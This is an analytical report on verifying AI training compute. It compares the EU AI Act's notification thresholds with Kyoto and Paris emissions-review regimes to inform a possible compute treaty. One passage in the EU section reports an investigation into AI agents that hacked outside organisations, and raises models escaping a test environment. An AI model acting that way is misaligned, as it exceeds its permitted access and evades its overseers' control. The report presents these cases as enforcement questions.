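A developer can use any method that, in its best judgement, gives a figure accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, but it must document its assumptions. This margin is sensible for an estimate made before training, but wide for a threshold set at exactly 10^25 FLOP. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used anything from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. Any report between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 10^25 could therefore come from an honest developer whose model is over the threshold. The guidelines only ask such a developer to keep monitoring its compute.

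So far this matters little for the largest developers, whose biggest runs have been far above the threshold. It would matter more for states spread on either side of a tier boundary. With a boundary at 100,000 H100-equivalents, the same margin would leave every declaration between 77,000 and 143,000 in doubt. Adding up reports from many companies would reduce the error if some were too high and others too low, but not if every company in the country used the method that gave the smallest number.

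The Commission can check reported compute against records of computing resources and energy consumption, which developers must keep and hand over on request. A run of 10^25 FLOP on H100s at 40% of their 16-bit speed takes about 7 million chip-hours, or roughly 8 gigawatt-hours of electricity at the power use implied by Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI. A company that reported only half of its compute would have to explain a large amount of extra electricity, but one that underreported by 15% could attribute the difference to inefficient chips.

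### Models that another company changes

Many companies take an existing model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the developer of a new model if the further training uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. If the original was in the upper class, the Commission presumes that the new model is too.

If a company doesn't know and cannot estimate how much compute the original model took to train, it has to use a third of the relevant legal threshold as its limit instead. For a model that took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a company that knows this figure can add up to 2 × 10^25 FLOP before it becomes responsible for the result, while one that doesn't know reaches its limit at about 3.3 × 10^24. This lower limit gives companies a good reason to find out the original figure. A treaty could treat gaps in a state's records the same way.

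The one-third rule also seems to leave a gap. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2.5 × 10^24, the total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold. But the first company stayed below the threshold and the second used less than a third of the original compute, so apparently neither has to notify the Commission.

The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act. But the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

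### The record so far

Since August 2, 2025, developers have had to notify the Commission, and the Commission has been able to classify models, but it could not impose fines until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed other parts of the Act but did not change this procedure. The European Commission's *Article 52*, consolidated as of July 27, 2026, shows no amendments, and the threshold in Article 51 is still 10^25.

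The AI Office, which enforces these rules within the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information to more than 30 companies on August 24, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk. Accounts differ on which companies received requests. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the recipients and notes that the Commission did not publish the full list. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that the requests went mainly to companies not yet in informal contact with the office, and that the Commission would not say whether OpenAI or Anthropic had received one.

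Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to trade secrets. As of early December 2026, it does not appear to have published the list or disclosed how many notifications it has received. No dispute over a compute estimate seems to have become public either. The lack of public disputes is only weak evidence that the estimates are good, since developers far above the threshold have nothing to dispute and a disagreement about a smaller model could stay confidential.

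Without the list, outsiders can't help identify models that are missing from it. A researcher who estimates that a model took 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train can't tell whether its developer notified the Commission, argued successfully for an exception, or said nothing. Even with the list, which would probably give only names, outsiders could spot a missing model but not a wrong compute figure. The Commission has opened other channels, including a tool for whistleblowers and another for complaints from companies that build on a model, but these work only if someone who knows the facts comes forward.

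The office also has few people to do the checking itself. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives the size of its evaluation unit, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times count of about 40 people in its AI safety unit.

The first investigation to attract wide attention concerns OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked outside organisations, not compute. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of one of the hacks from a company blog post. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research and development before release.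 This exclusion is hard to reconcile with a duty to notify before training is finished. The same exclusion would be a serious flaw in a treaty, because a government could train a powerful model for its own use without ever putting it on the market.

### The American reporting rule and its repeal

The United States briefly required reports on both training runs and hardware. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies also had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster in a single data centre capable of 10^20 operations per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or 50,000 at 8-bit, and the order did not specify the precision.

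The department proposed quarterly reporting in September 2024 but never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, and Congress has not written a comparable duty into law. If the United States joined a tiered treaty, it would first need a new legal basis for collecting the company figures that make up its declaration.

US states have partly filled the gap. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Huxiu notes that later retraining counts towards the total. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, but they don't have to notify the state when a run crosses the threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were below it. An Illinois law goes further in one respect, because a company can fall under it just by developing a model.

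### What a treaty could borrow

A presumption would let a treaty body move a state up a tier without first proving that the state's compute is dangerous. A right of rebuttal would help a country whose chips mostly serve foreign customers, provided its new duties applied while its rebuttal was considered. The power to designate would matter most for states that report nothing, since the body could act on other evidence.

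The Act's penalties would be much harder to copy in a treaty. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Cornelißen points out that it can also punish a company for giving false or incomplete answers to a request for information, or for refusing access to a model. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, where foreign developers want to keep selling. A treaty body would have no comparable power over a large state, which could refuse to pay, bar inspectors or leave the treaty.

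Governments could apply similar penalties to domestic companies, and a treaty could require them to. This would make the company reports behind a national declaration more reliable, but it would not stop a government that received accurate reports from declaring a smaller total.

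## The Kyoto Protocol: reviewed greenhouse-gas inventories with numerical triggers

Under the Kyoto Protocol, governments reported their own greenhouse-gas emissions every year and foreign experts checked each report. A country whose reporting failed a set of numerical tests could lose its right to trade emissions. The protocol, a 1997 treaty under the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), limited the emissions of developed countries, first for the years 2008 to 2012. Developing countries had no limits and much lighter reporting duties.

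Each limit was a number of tonnes. A country that had emitted 100 million tonnes in its base year, usually 1990, and had promised an 8% cut could emit 92 million tonnes a year, or 460 million over the five years. A government that expected to stay below its limit could sell the spare tonnes to one that expected to go over. Governments could also earn extra tonnes by paying for projects that cut emissions abroad.

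These rules gave a government two reasons to misreport. If it understated its current emissions by 5 million tonnes a year, it would have 25 million more tonnes to sell after five years, or 25 million fewer to buy. It could also raise its limit from the start by overstating its base-year emissions.

### How a country made its inventory

An inventory estimates a country's total greenhouse-gas emissions for a year. Statisticians calculate most of these emissions by multiplying the amount of an activity by an emission factor, rather than measuring them directly. If power stations burned 10 million tonnes of coal and each tonne releases about 2.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, the inventory shows 24 million tonnes.

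The protocol's members adopted the detailed rules in Montreal in 2005. Every developed country had to maintain a "national system", the offices, staff and procedures that produce the inventory. According to the rules on the UNFCCC website, one national body had overall responsibility. It had to decide who would collect which data, identify the most important sources, estimate the uncertainty of each figure, and archive every emission factor and data set so that reviewers could retrace the calculation.

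The government then filled in a standard set of tables, used by every country, and attached a report explaining its methods. It had to calculate carbon dioxide from fossil fuels twice, by its own method and by the "reference approach", which starts from the fuel the country produced and imported, minus what it exported or stored. If a country imported 50 million tonnes of coal and its power stations, factories and homes accounted for only 42 million, reviewers would ask about the rest. The second calculation was therefore a partial test of whether the inventory was complete, and it used records already kept for customs and tax.

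The inventory for 2008 was due on April 15, 2010, which left governments about 15 months to prepare it.

### The review

An expert review team examined each inventory. Governments nominated the experts, who served in a personal capacity, and the UNFCCC secretariat chose the members of each team. No reviewer could be a citizen of the country under review or have been nominated or funded by it. Each team had two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, and the same team could not review a country two years in a row.

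*Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?* (Pulles, 2016) describes the two usual review formats. In a central review, a team spent a week at the UNFCCC's offices in Bonn going through three to five countries' inventories. In an in-country review, a smaller team spent the week with the people who had compiled a single inventory. Every country had at least one in-country review during the five years, but these reviews required the country's consent, so reviewers could not arrive unannounced.

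The timetable ran from the date on which the inventory was due.

| Step | Latest week |
|---|---|
| Team drafts a report on whether the submission is complete | 4 |
| Team finishes that report | 10 |
| Team sends the country a list of problems | 25 |
| Country answers, and may revise its estimates | 31 |
| Team sends a draft report, with any adjustments | 39 |
| Country comments, and accepts or rejects the adjustments | 43 |
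| Team finishes its report | 47 |

The team could put questions to the government at any stage. It compared the figures with those of earlier years and, where feasible, with outside statistics. A government could mark data as confidential but could not withhold them from the team on that ground. If it did not supply what the team needed to judge an estimate, the team had to assume that the estimate broke the rules.

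Most problems were supposed to be resolved with a corrected figure or a better explanation. The final report listed a problem as a "question of implementation" only if it was still unresolved, concerned a mandatory rule and affected the country's commitments. These questions went to the protocol's Compliance Committee. The review team had to refrain from political judgement and could not change a country's legal position.

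### Adjustments

Under Article 5.2 of the protocol, reviewers could substitute a cautious estimate only if a figure was missing or the country had not followed the agreed methods, and only after giving the country a chance to correct the problem. They could not replace a figure calculated by those methods just because they suspected it was too low.

The rules ranked the methods that a team could use. The first choice was a simple standard calculation with default emission factors. If the data for that were unavailable, the team could extend the trend from earlier years, use a related quantity such as economic output, work from another gas in the same inventory, or apply an average from similar countries. The team then multiplied the result by a conservativeness factor:

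adjusted estimate = basic estimate × conservativeness factor

Suppose a country leaves the methane from its landfills out of its inventory. The reviewers estimate the missing emissions at 9 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, multiply that by 1.1, the factor for that kind of source, and add 9.9 million tonnes to the country's emissions. If the government thinks this is too much, it can collect proper landfill data and submit a revised estimate, which replaces the adjustment once reviewers accept it. Uncertainty thus counted against a country with poor data until it improved them.

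For 2008 to 2012, an adjustment could not lower a country's reported figure. For the base year, an adjustment could not raise the figure, because a higher one would have given the country a larger limit. Base-year adjustments became permanent once the limit had been fixed.

An adjustment took legal effect without a vote if the country accepted it, and failure to reply in time counted as acceptance. The adjusted figure then went into the accounts that determined whether the country had met its limit. If the country objected, the dispute went to the Compliance Committee, which had 12 weeks to decide.

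Even under this procedure, reviewers still depended on data from the government. They were told to prefer the country's own data unless those data had caused the problem, in which case they were to use statistics from international organisations. One criterion for choosing these statistics was that countries had originally produced the data. A government that gave the same false coal figure to its inventory office and to the International Energy Agency would have passed a comparison of the two.

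### Five numerical triggers

Adjustments corrected the accounts. A separate rule dealt with countries whose reporting was unreliable. Paragraph 3 of decision 15/CMP.1, in the UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006), contains five triggers. A country failed the reporting requirements for emissions trading if any one of the following was true:

1. It did not submit its annual inventory, including both the tables and the explanatory report, within six weeks of the due date.
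2. It gave no estimate for a source that had made up 7% or more of its total emissions in the most recent reviewed inventory to include that source.
3. In any single year of the commitment period, its total emissions after adjustment were more than 7% above the total it had submitted.
4. The percentages calculated for the third trigger, added up over all the years reviewed so far, came to more than 20.
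5. Reviewers had calculated an adjustment for the same key source in three successive years, and that source made up 2% or more of the country's emissions. A country was exempt if it had asked the Compliance Committee for help with the problem before 2008 and was receiving that help.

A key source is one that strongly affects a country's total or its trend. The totals cover energy, industry, agriculture and waste, but leave out forests and other land use, which are much harder to estimate.

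A hypothetical example shows how the triggers work together. A country reports total emissions of 200 million tonnes every year. It calculates its landfill emissions, 4% of the total, by a method the rules do not allow, and it never corrects the method. Reviewers also find other faults in some years.

| Inventory for | Submitted (million tonnes) | After adjustment | Excess | Sum of percentages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
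| 2008 | 200 | 206 | 3% | 3 |
| 2009 | 200 | 212 | 6% | 9 |
| 2010 | 200 | 212 | 6% | 15 |
| 2011 | 200 | 213 | 6.5% | 21.5 |
| 2012 | 200 | 216 | 8% | 29.5 |

The country submits its 2009 inventory on May 20, 2011, five weeks late but a week inside the limit. The review of the 2010 inventory is the third in a row to adjust the landfill figure, which meets the fifth trigger. The government mistakenly leaves cement plants out of the 2011 inventory. They produce about 3% of emissions, too little to meet the second trigger, but the adjustment for them helps push the sum of the percentages over 20, which meets the fourth. The error is large enough to meet the third trigger by itself only in 2012.

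The fourth and fifth triggers were useful against a country that made moderate errors every year, but they still allowed some of these errors. A country with adjustments of exactly 4% in each of the five years, for different sources, would have reached a total of 20 without exceeding it. The errors would not have helped it meet its emissions limit, because the adjusted figures counted against that limit.

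The triggers were weaker against deliberate underreporting because they counted only errors that reviewers found and the country then failed to correct. A government that reviewers caught reporting 15% too little could have sent an acceptable revision within six weeks. The team would then have had nothing to adjust, and the third and fourth triggers would have recorded no error. This leniency makes sense for statisticians who make honest mistakes, but it also meant that a government deciding whether to cheat risked little more than embarrassment the first time it was caught.

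### Who decided

A country that failed the requirements could lose its right to trade emissions and to use the protocol's two schemes for earning emissions credits through projects abroad. The reviewers calculated the percentages, but the enforcement branch of the Compliance Committee decided whether to suspend those rights. A country that had qualified for trading kept its rights unless the branch ruled against it.

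The protocol's parties elected the branch's ten members, who had legal experience and served as individuals. One came from each of the five UN regional groups, one from the small island states, two from developed countries and two from developing ones. If they could not agree, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes, including majorities of both the developed-country and developing-country members, so neither group could suspend a country over the other's opposition.

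In cases about trading rights, the country had four weeks to reply in writing and could ask for a hearing. The branch then issued a preliminary finding, allowed another four weeks for a reply, and made a final decision within two weeks of receiving it. The process took a little over three months. The conference of all the parties could hear appeals only about emission limits, and only from a country that believed it had been denied due process. The conference needed a three-quarters majority to override the branch.

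Once the branch had accepted the reviewers' percentages, the numerical triggers left it little to judge, so the system was nearly automatic. The final decision still required a vote, but ten elected individuals cast it instead of governments.

Suspension hurt some countries more than others. Emissions in the former Soviet Union and central Europe had fallen steeply as heavy industry collapsed after 1990, leaving governments there with many spare tonnes to sell. Suspension would have had little effect on a country that met its limit through its own cuts and had no plans to trade.

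### Greece, 2007 to 2008

Greece was the first country to lose its trading rights, although nobody had shown that its emissions figures were wrong. The UNFCCC's *Annual report of the Compliance Committee* (2008) contains the decisions in the case.

During the first half of 2007, Greece's environment ministry took over responsibility for compiling the national inventory from an outside contractor. The expert review team arrived during the handover. It could not establish who was responsible for what, or whether the contractor had passed on its knowledge, and it had no opportunity to meet the new staff. Its report, which reached the UNFCCC's secretariat on December 28, 2007, listed the national system as an unresolved problem.

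The enforcement branch took up the case on January 22, 2008. It invited four experts, two of whom had been on the review team, to advise it, and held a hearing in Bonn on March 4 and 5. Greece said it had made significant progress with a new system, but by then it had handed part of the technical work to another contractor, and the experts had the same worries about this second change. The branch also noted that Greece had submitted its inventory for 2005 more than seven months late. On March 6 it issued a preliminary finding that Greece had broken the rules on national systems.

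Greece submitted its next inventory on time in April 2008. The branch replied that meeting the deadline did not prove that the national system worked, and on April 17 it confirmed its finding by eight votes to one. Greece immediately lost its trading rights and had three months to produce a plan to fix the problem.

The plan arrived on July 16. In October the branch judged that it contained too little information and asked for a new one. Meanwhile, a new review team had visited Greece and examined the new system's inventory. It published a favourable report on October 17. The reviewers had discussed the whole system with the staff, and the new inventory team had received the old contractor's data. Ministry employees would work alongside the current contractor throughout its five-year contract, others would fill in when staff left, and the ministry would keep its own archive.

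On October 27 Greece sent a revised plan and asked for its rights back. The branch restored them by consensus on November 13, 2008, according to the UNFCCC's *Decision under paragraph 2 of section X* (2008). The suspension had lasted almost seven months.

The branch based this decision on a judgement about whether an office could be relied on to produce good figures in future, not on any of the five numerical triggers. This kind of test can catch a weak system before it produces a serious error, but it is much less predictable than a percentage threshold. The branch asked its advisers what standard of technical competence other countries met and how anyone measured the "capacity for timely performance". At its fourth meeting, when it decided the Greek case, it also raised the need for review teams to treat all countries alike.

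### The other cases

The UNFCCC lists 12 enforcement branch cases involving 11 states: Greece, Canada, Croatia, Bulgaria, Romania, Ukraine, Lithuania, Slovakia, Monaco, Kazakhstan and Liechtenstein. Ukraine appears twice.

Not every case led to a suspension. Reviewers found that Canada's registry, the electronic record of its tradable tonnes, did not meet the rules. The branch received the case in April 2008 and dropped it two months later.

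Weak institutions were a more common problem than false numbers. Romania's case, like the Greek one, concerned its national system. The Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Romania under the Kyoto Protocol* dates the final decision to August 2011 and the decision on restoring its rights to July 2012, nearly eleven months later. Lithuania's national system failed to estimate and report emissions by the required methods, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Lithuania under the Kyoto Protocol*. Kazakhstan's case did involve the figures, and the Climate Litigation Database's *United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* lists adjustments to its estimates for carbon dioxide, methane and nitrous oxide, along with failures in its reporting and registry.

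Croatia contested its case hardest. In 2006 the UNFCCC's members had allowed it to add 3.5 million tonnes to its base-year emissions, and Croatia used the higher figure to calculate its limit under the Kyoto Protocol. Its target was 95% of the base year, so the addition raised its limit by about 16.6 million tonnes over five years. According to the Climate Litigation Database's *Non-compliance Procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol*, the reviewers rejected the addition because the protocol had its own rules for calculating limits.

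The enforcement branch agreed with the reviewers on November 26, 2009. Croatia appealed to the conference of the parties, arguing that Bulgaria, Romania, Poland, Hungary and Slovenia had all received similar flexibility on the same grounds (UNFCCC, *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch*, 2010). The conference never ruled on this argument. IISD (2011), a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations, announced in August of that year that Croatia had withdrawn the appeal. Croatia accepted the reviewers' calculation and asked for its trading rights back.

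Croatia had been barred from trading for well over a year by then, and this seems to have put more pressure on it than the legal argument did. The case also shows that a rule with precise numbers can still produce a long dispute if two decisions imply different starting figures.

The record offers little evidence of how the system would have handled a powerful country that refused to cooperate. Most of the eleven were small or were still rebuilding their administrations after communism. The United States never joined the protocol. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, withdrew in 2012, before the accounts for the first period were settled. The enforcement branch had no power to keep it in.

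### What the reviews cost and what they changed

In 2016 Pulles, a Dutch emissions specialist who had served as a lead reviewer, estimated how much working time the reviews took. About 200 reviewers and UNFCCC staff received a short online questionnaire about how long each task took them, and 46 replied. From their answers, Pulles calculated that a central review took about 83 working days per country and an in-country review about 150, counting everyone on the team and in the secretariat.

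There were 40 to 44 reviews a year between 2009 and 2014, about a fifth of them in-country. At 150 working days for each in-country review and 83 for each of the others, 40 reviews took nearly 3,900 days (8 × 150 + 32 × 83). Pulles gives a rounded total of 4,000 working days a year, equivalent to some 18 people working full time. The secretariat did about a quarter of this work. The figure relies on people's recollections, and those who replied may have been the ones who put in the most work. It also leaves out the time that governments spent preparing inventories and answering questions.

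To find out what this effort achieved, Pulles compared countries' figures across submissions. Governments reported their 2008 emissions in five successive inventories, submitted from 2010 to 2014, and each time could revise them in response to reviewers or because they had better data. Most revisions were between 0.03% and 3%, with about as many decreases as increases. Countries generally stated an uncertainty of 3% to 8% for their national totals, so the revised figures were mostly within the range of the original ones. Land use was an exception. Some countries, including Germany and Australia, reported in one year that their land had emitted greenhouse gases in 2008 and in another that it had absorbed them.

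This result may mean that the reports were already sound. If governments had been hiding emissions and reviewers had found them, most revisions should have been upward. The even split suggests statistical noise. Pulles compares the review to a sledgehammer used to crack a nut, and proposes that review teams ignore any problem smaller than a third or a half of the stated uncertainty, as long as the national system works.

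The other reading is that the reviews could not have found a serious error, because they checked whether a country had followed the rules, not what it had emitted. Pulles also notes that reviewers compared each submission with the agreed methods but did not test it against independent measurements, such as the concentration of gases in the air. If the approved factor for leaks from gas pipelines were half the true value, every country could use it correctly, pass every review and repeat the same error every year. Stable figures would be expected in that case too.

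The study doesn't establish which of these readings is correct. The even split is evidence that reviewers did not regularly uncover large hidden emissions, but it doesn't show whether there were emissions that nobody uncovered. Pulles also started with inventories from a time when most national systems were well established, so any large improvements from the first years of review would not appear in the results. Pulles acknowledges that governments may have reported carefully because they knew that somebody would check, but the study can't measure this deterrent effect because no comparable group of countries reported without being reviewed.

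Reviews probably did improve the documentation. *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019), which Pulles co-authored, reports "material improvements" in the quality of countries' submissions and attributes them directly to the reviews. The two findings are compatible, because a country can explain its methods much better and fill small gaps without its total changing much.

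Pulles also identifies a problem that applies to any treaty with thresholds. A country either meets its limit or does not, but its emissions are known only to within a few percent. Suppose a country has a limit of 460 million tonnes and reports 455 million, with an uncertainty of 5%. The true figure could be between about 432 and 478 million. Reviewers could not determine scientifically whether the country had complied, and the legal answer would depend on chance. According to Pulles, this never happened in the first commitment period, but it would probably happen often in a treaty that placed states in tiers by compute, because every state whose total was growing towards a boundary would pass through the uncertain range.

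### A figure two years old

Reviews were slow even when they ran on schedule. The inventory for 2008 was due in April 2010, and the reviewers had until about March 2011 to finish. Pulles puts the usual delay at a little more than two years after the end of the inventory year. Some of the first reviews overran the 12-month limit. In its 2008 report, the UNFCCC committee complained that the review of Canada's initial report took almost 13 months and that of the European Community's almost 14, and it warned of a shortage of experts.

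A decision on a country's rights took even longer. Romania lost its trading rights in August 2011 because of problems in the inventory it had submitted in 2010. That inventory covered emissions up to 2008, so the most recent of them were 32 months old by the time Romania lost its rights.

This delay does little harm for greenhouse gases. A country's emissions seldom change by more than a few percent a year, so a two-year-old figure is still a fair estimate of current emissions. The Kyoto limits also applied to total emissions over five years, and governments had time after the last review to buy allowances to cover any shortfall.

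Compute grows much faster. If a quantity doubles at regular intervals, the share of the current total that an old figure represents is

reviewed figure ÷ current total = 1 ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)

With a delay of two years and a doubling time of one year, the reviewed figure is 1 ÷ 2², or a quarter, of the current one. Suppose a state had 30,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. By the end of 2026, when reviewers confirmed this number, the state would have 120,000. Under a treaty with a boundary at 100,000, it would still be in the lower tier because the confirmed figure, though correct, was for 2024. With the 32-month delay of the Romanian case, the reviewed figure would be about a sixth of the current one.

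Annual doubling is a plausible assumption, since Epoch AI estimates that the capacity available to OpenAI more than tripled during 2025. If a state's total tripled every year, a two-year-old figure would be a ninth of the current one.

A compute treaty could shorten the delay considerably. Preparing the inventory took more than half of the time between the end of the year and the final Kyoto report, because statisticians had to wait for data on fuel, livestock and waste from across the economy. Companies that own data centres should know how many chips they have at any time. If governments declared their totals within a month and reviewers finished five months later, the reviewed figure would be about 71% of the current one, assuming holdings double every year. A state with a reviewed total of 80,000 H100-equivalents would by then have about 113,000, so even a six-month delay could leave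 it in the wrong tier.

Keeping the figures that recent would also require reviews at least twice a year. At the Kyoto rate of 83 days for a central review, reviewing 40 states twice a year would take more than 6,600 working days, not counting visits to data centres.

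## The Paris Agreement: reporting by states with little capacity

The Kyoto Protocol's strict reporting rules applied to about 40 countries, most of them fairly rich. The Paris Agreement of 2015 extended regular reporting to nearly every state, including many that had never produced an annual emissions inventory. Each member writes its own climate pledge, then reports its emissions and progress. A compute treaty open to all states would have the same mix of members, from countries with large statistical offices to countries where two or three people handle the whole subject.

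### One set of rules, with exceptions a country grants itself

Before Paris, developing countries reported under looser rules and at irregular intervals. A Washington Post investigation in 2021 found that 45 countries had supplied no new emissions figures since 2009. Under the Paris rules, members must submit a biennial transparency report with an emissions inventory and an account of progress towards their pledge. *The Enhanced Transparency Framework in Practice* (Kosma, 2024) describes two exceptions. The least developed countries and small island states may report at their discretion. Other developing countries must report but may use "flexibility", which lets them follow an easier version of certain rules.

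| Rule | Standard version | Flexible version |
|---|---|---|
| Gases in the inventory | Seven | At least three |
| Years covered | Every year since 1990 | The pledge's reference year, and every year from 2020 |
| Most recent data | At most two years old | At most three years old |
| Sources small enough to leave out | Below 0.05% of emissions or 500,000 tonnes, whichever is lower | Below 0.1% or 1 million tonnes, whichever is lower |

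A developing country decides for itself whether it needs an easier version of a reporting rule. It has to say which rule it is relaxing, name the constraint, and give its own estimate of when it will solve the problem. According to the UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026), it doesn't need to explain the choice when the relaxed rule concerns only how the review is run.

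Suppose a country leaves four industrial gases out of its inventory because its customs office keeps no record of refrigerant imports, and promises to include them by 2030. As under Kyoto, a team of foreign experts reviews the report. The team can point out if the explanation or the date is missing, but it isn't allowed to ask whether the country could have counted the gases already or whether 2030 is a reasonable date, and in 2030 the government can set a later one.

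The Kyoto reviewers could fill a gap with a deliberately high estimate, so missing data put a country at a disadvantage. Paris reviewers can't do this. They recommend improvements and, if a developing country wants help, list what it would need to make them. They can't judge whether a pledge is ambitious enough, and their reports don't change a country's obligations.

When a country fails to submit a mandatory report, a compliance committee opens a case without a vote by other governments. In 2025 it opened 208 cases over missing reports and pledges, according to the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026). A tiered treaty would need this kind of automatic trigger, but here it leads to a letter and an offer to talk, and the committee describes itself as non-punitive. The committee can take up poor reporting only if the country consents and the inconsistencies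 are "significant and persistent". As of May 2026, lead reviewers were still helping it work out what that phrase means.

The argument for this leniency is reasonable. C2ES's *Capitalizing On Transparency to Accelerate Climate Action* presents the non-intrusive, non-punitive design as a good basis for productive conversation. A government is more likely to admit a gap in its data if it risks nothing by doing so. But the argument holds only if admitting a gap carries no penalty, and moving to a higher tier would be a penalty.

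### Who has reported

About 90 countries filed their first report by the deadline of December 31, 2024 (Green Network Asia, *Countries Submit the First Biennial Transparency Report for Climate Transparency*). About 57 of the first 90 or so were developing countries (Sustainability Online, *90 parties to the Paris Agreement have submitted Biennial Transparency Reports*). Two months later the total was 105, and all 90 countries that had still not reported were developing countries (Pingault and Martius, 2025, *Assessing the first Biennial Transparency Reports submitted to the UNFCCC*). By March 2026, 130 reports had arrived, 88 of them from developing countries (Icmeli, 2026, *Transparency Outlook*).

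The compliance committee's figures for July 2026 and a June count in the UNFCCC's *Experience and challenges related to implementing Article 13 of the Paris Agreement* (2026) together show how the two groups of members differ.

| Group, mid-2026 | Members | Had reported | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countries that must report | 119 | 105 | 14 |
| Least developed countries and small island states | 75 | 27 | 48 |

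About 18 months after the deadline, 88% of the countries required to report had done so, compared with 36% of those given a choice. Poverty explains some of the difference, but having a choice may too, because a small environment ministry with other work to do can put off an optional report. The 48 missing reports break no rule. They also can't be treated as nil declarations, because a country that didn't report may have little to report or may not have counted.

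The missing countries accounted for a disproportionately small share of emissions. The hundred or so reports in the UNFCCC's *2025 Synthesis Report of Biennial Transparency Reports* (2025) came from roughly half of the agreement's members but covered about 75% of the world's 2020 emissions.

By November 17, 2026, the total had reached 140, and reviewers had completed 112 reviews. These counts come from a draft, the UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026). *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (Stiell, 2026) confirmed that the November climate conference failed to agree on the draft.

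The second reports are due on December 31, 2026. In May, the UNFCCC's *Second Biennial Transparency Reports* (2026) listed emissions inventories from 38 members, nearly all industrialised, and no complete second reports. These filings are weak evidence of how many members will meet the deadline, because the industrialised countries file an inventory every April anyway.

### The United States stops

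The United States is not on the same list. It filed its first report in December 2024, in the last weeks of the Biden administration. President Trump ordered a withdrawal from the Paris Agreement in January 2025, and it took effect on January 27, 2026, so the United States owes no second report.

American officials had the staff and data to continue reporting. They prepared the national inventory due in April 2025, but the government didn't submit it. The Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group, obtained the document through a freedom-of-information request and published it.

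Workshops and grants can't help with a case like this. The compliance committee has no authority over a country that has left, and its patient letter-writing was not designed for one that could report and chose not to. For a compute treaty, losing one such member could matter more than 48 small members failing to report.

### Too few reviewers, too little money

Extending the rules to all members also multiplied the number of reports to check. If every member filed every two years, reviewers would have about 97 reports a year. Pulles estimated that a central review under Kyoto took 83 working days. At that rate, reviewing the Paris reports would take about 8,000 working days a year, twice the Kyoto total, and the Paris reports cover more than emissions.

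Before the first reports arrived, lead reviewers spoke of a "pressing need" to attract and train new experts (EnviroNews Nigeria's *Experts gear up for new wave of climate reports under Paris Agreement*). The UNFCCC had certified 1,700 experts by June 2025 (Global Issues' *How Many Developing Countries Are Forging Paths to Climate Accountability at SB62*, 2025), but the 50 reviews completed in 2024 and 2025 used just over 300 (EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency*). Certified experts no longer seem to be the main shortage. In their May 2026 conclusions, the lead reviewers asked for hands-on practice for new experts, mentioned financial constraints, and said the reviews planned for the rest of 2026 and for 2027 depend on extra contributions.

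The pace of reviews has nonetheless picked up, with 62 completed between January and mid-November 2026. To save work, a team in Kigali reviewed several of the least developed countries together for the first time in May. Industrialised countries' inventories also get a simplified check in the years between full reports, and in 2027 this check will test the consistency of only the latest five years of data.

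After the review, each country presents its report to other governments and answers their questions. A record 37 countries did so in June 2026, according to the UNFCCC's *Record number of countries present climate progress through transparency reports* (2026). In principle, this session could make up for the limits on reviewers, because rival governments can ask awkward questions. The Center for Global Sustainability's *The Quiet Success of the Paris Agreement Enhanced Transparency Framework* judges the first round a solid start, but finds that governments and campaigners paid the public stage far less attention than its designers envisioned.

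### What a capacity gap consists of

The reports describe specific problems behind the phrase "lack of capacity". For example, an official in an environment ministry needs to know how much cement the country's kilns produced. The company regards the figure as a commercial secret, and no law requires the company or the industry ministry to share it. The official takes a number from a six-year-old survey and scales it up with economic growth, and a foreign consultant turns the result into an emissions estimate. The grant that pays the consultant then ends, and two years later a new official can't find the spreadsheet.

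The example is invented, but each part of it matches complaints in the UNFCCC's June 2026 synthesis. Some countries (six to 20, in the synthesis's usage) reported weak or absent legal requirements for other institutions to supply data. Many (more than 20) had trouble getting commercially sensitive figures from companies, relied heavily on international consultants, and had only a few trained people, so when they left, the office lost their knowledge. Grants also took so long to arrive that national teams could break up between reports. Greece lost its Kyoto trading rights over a similar handover between contractors, so the problem isn't limited to poor countries.

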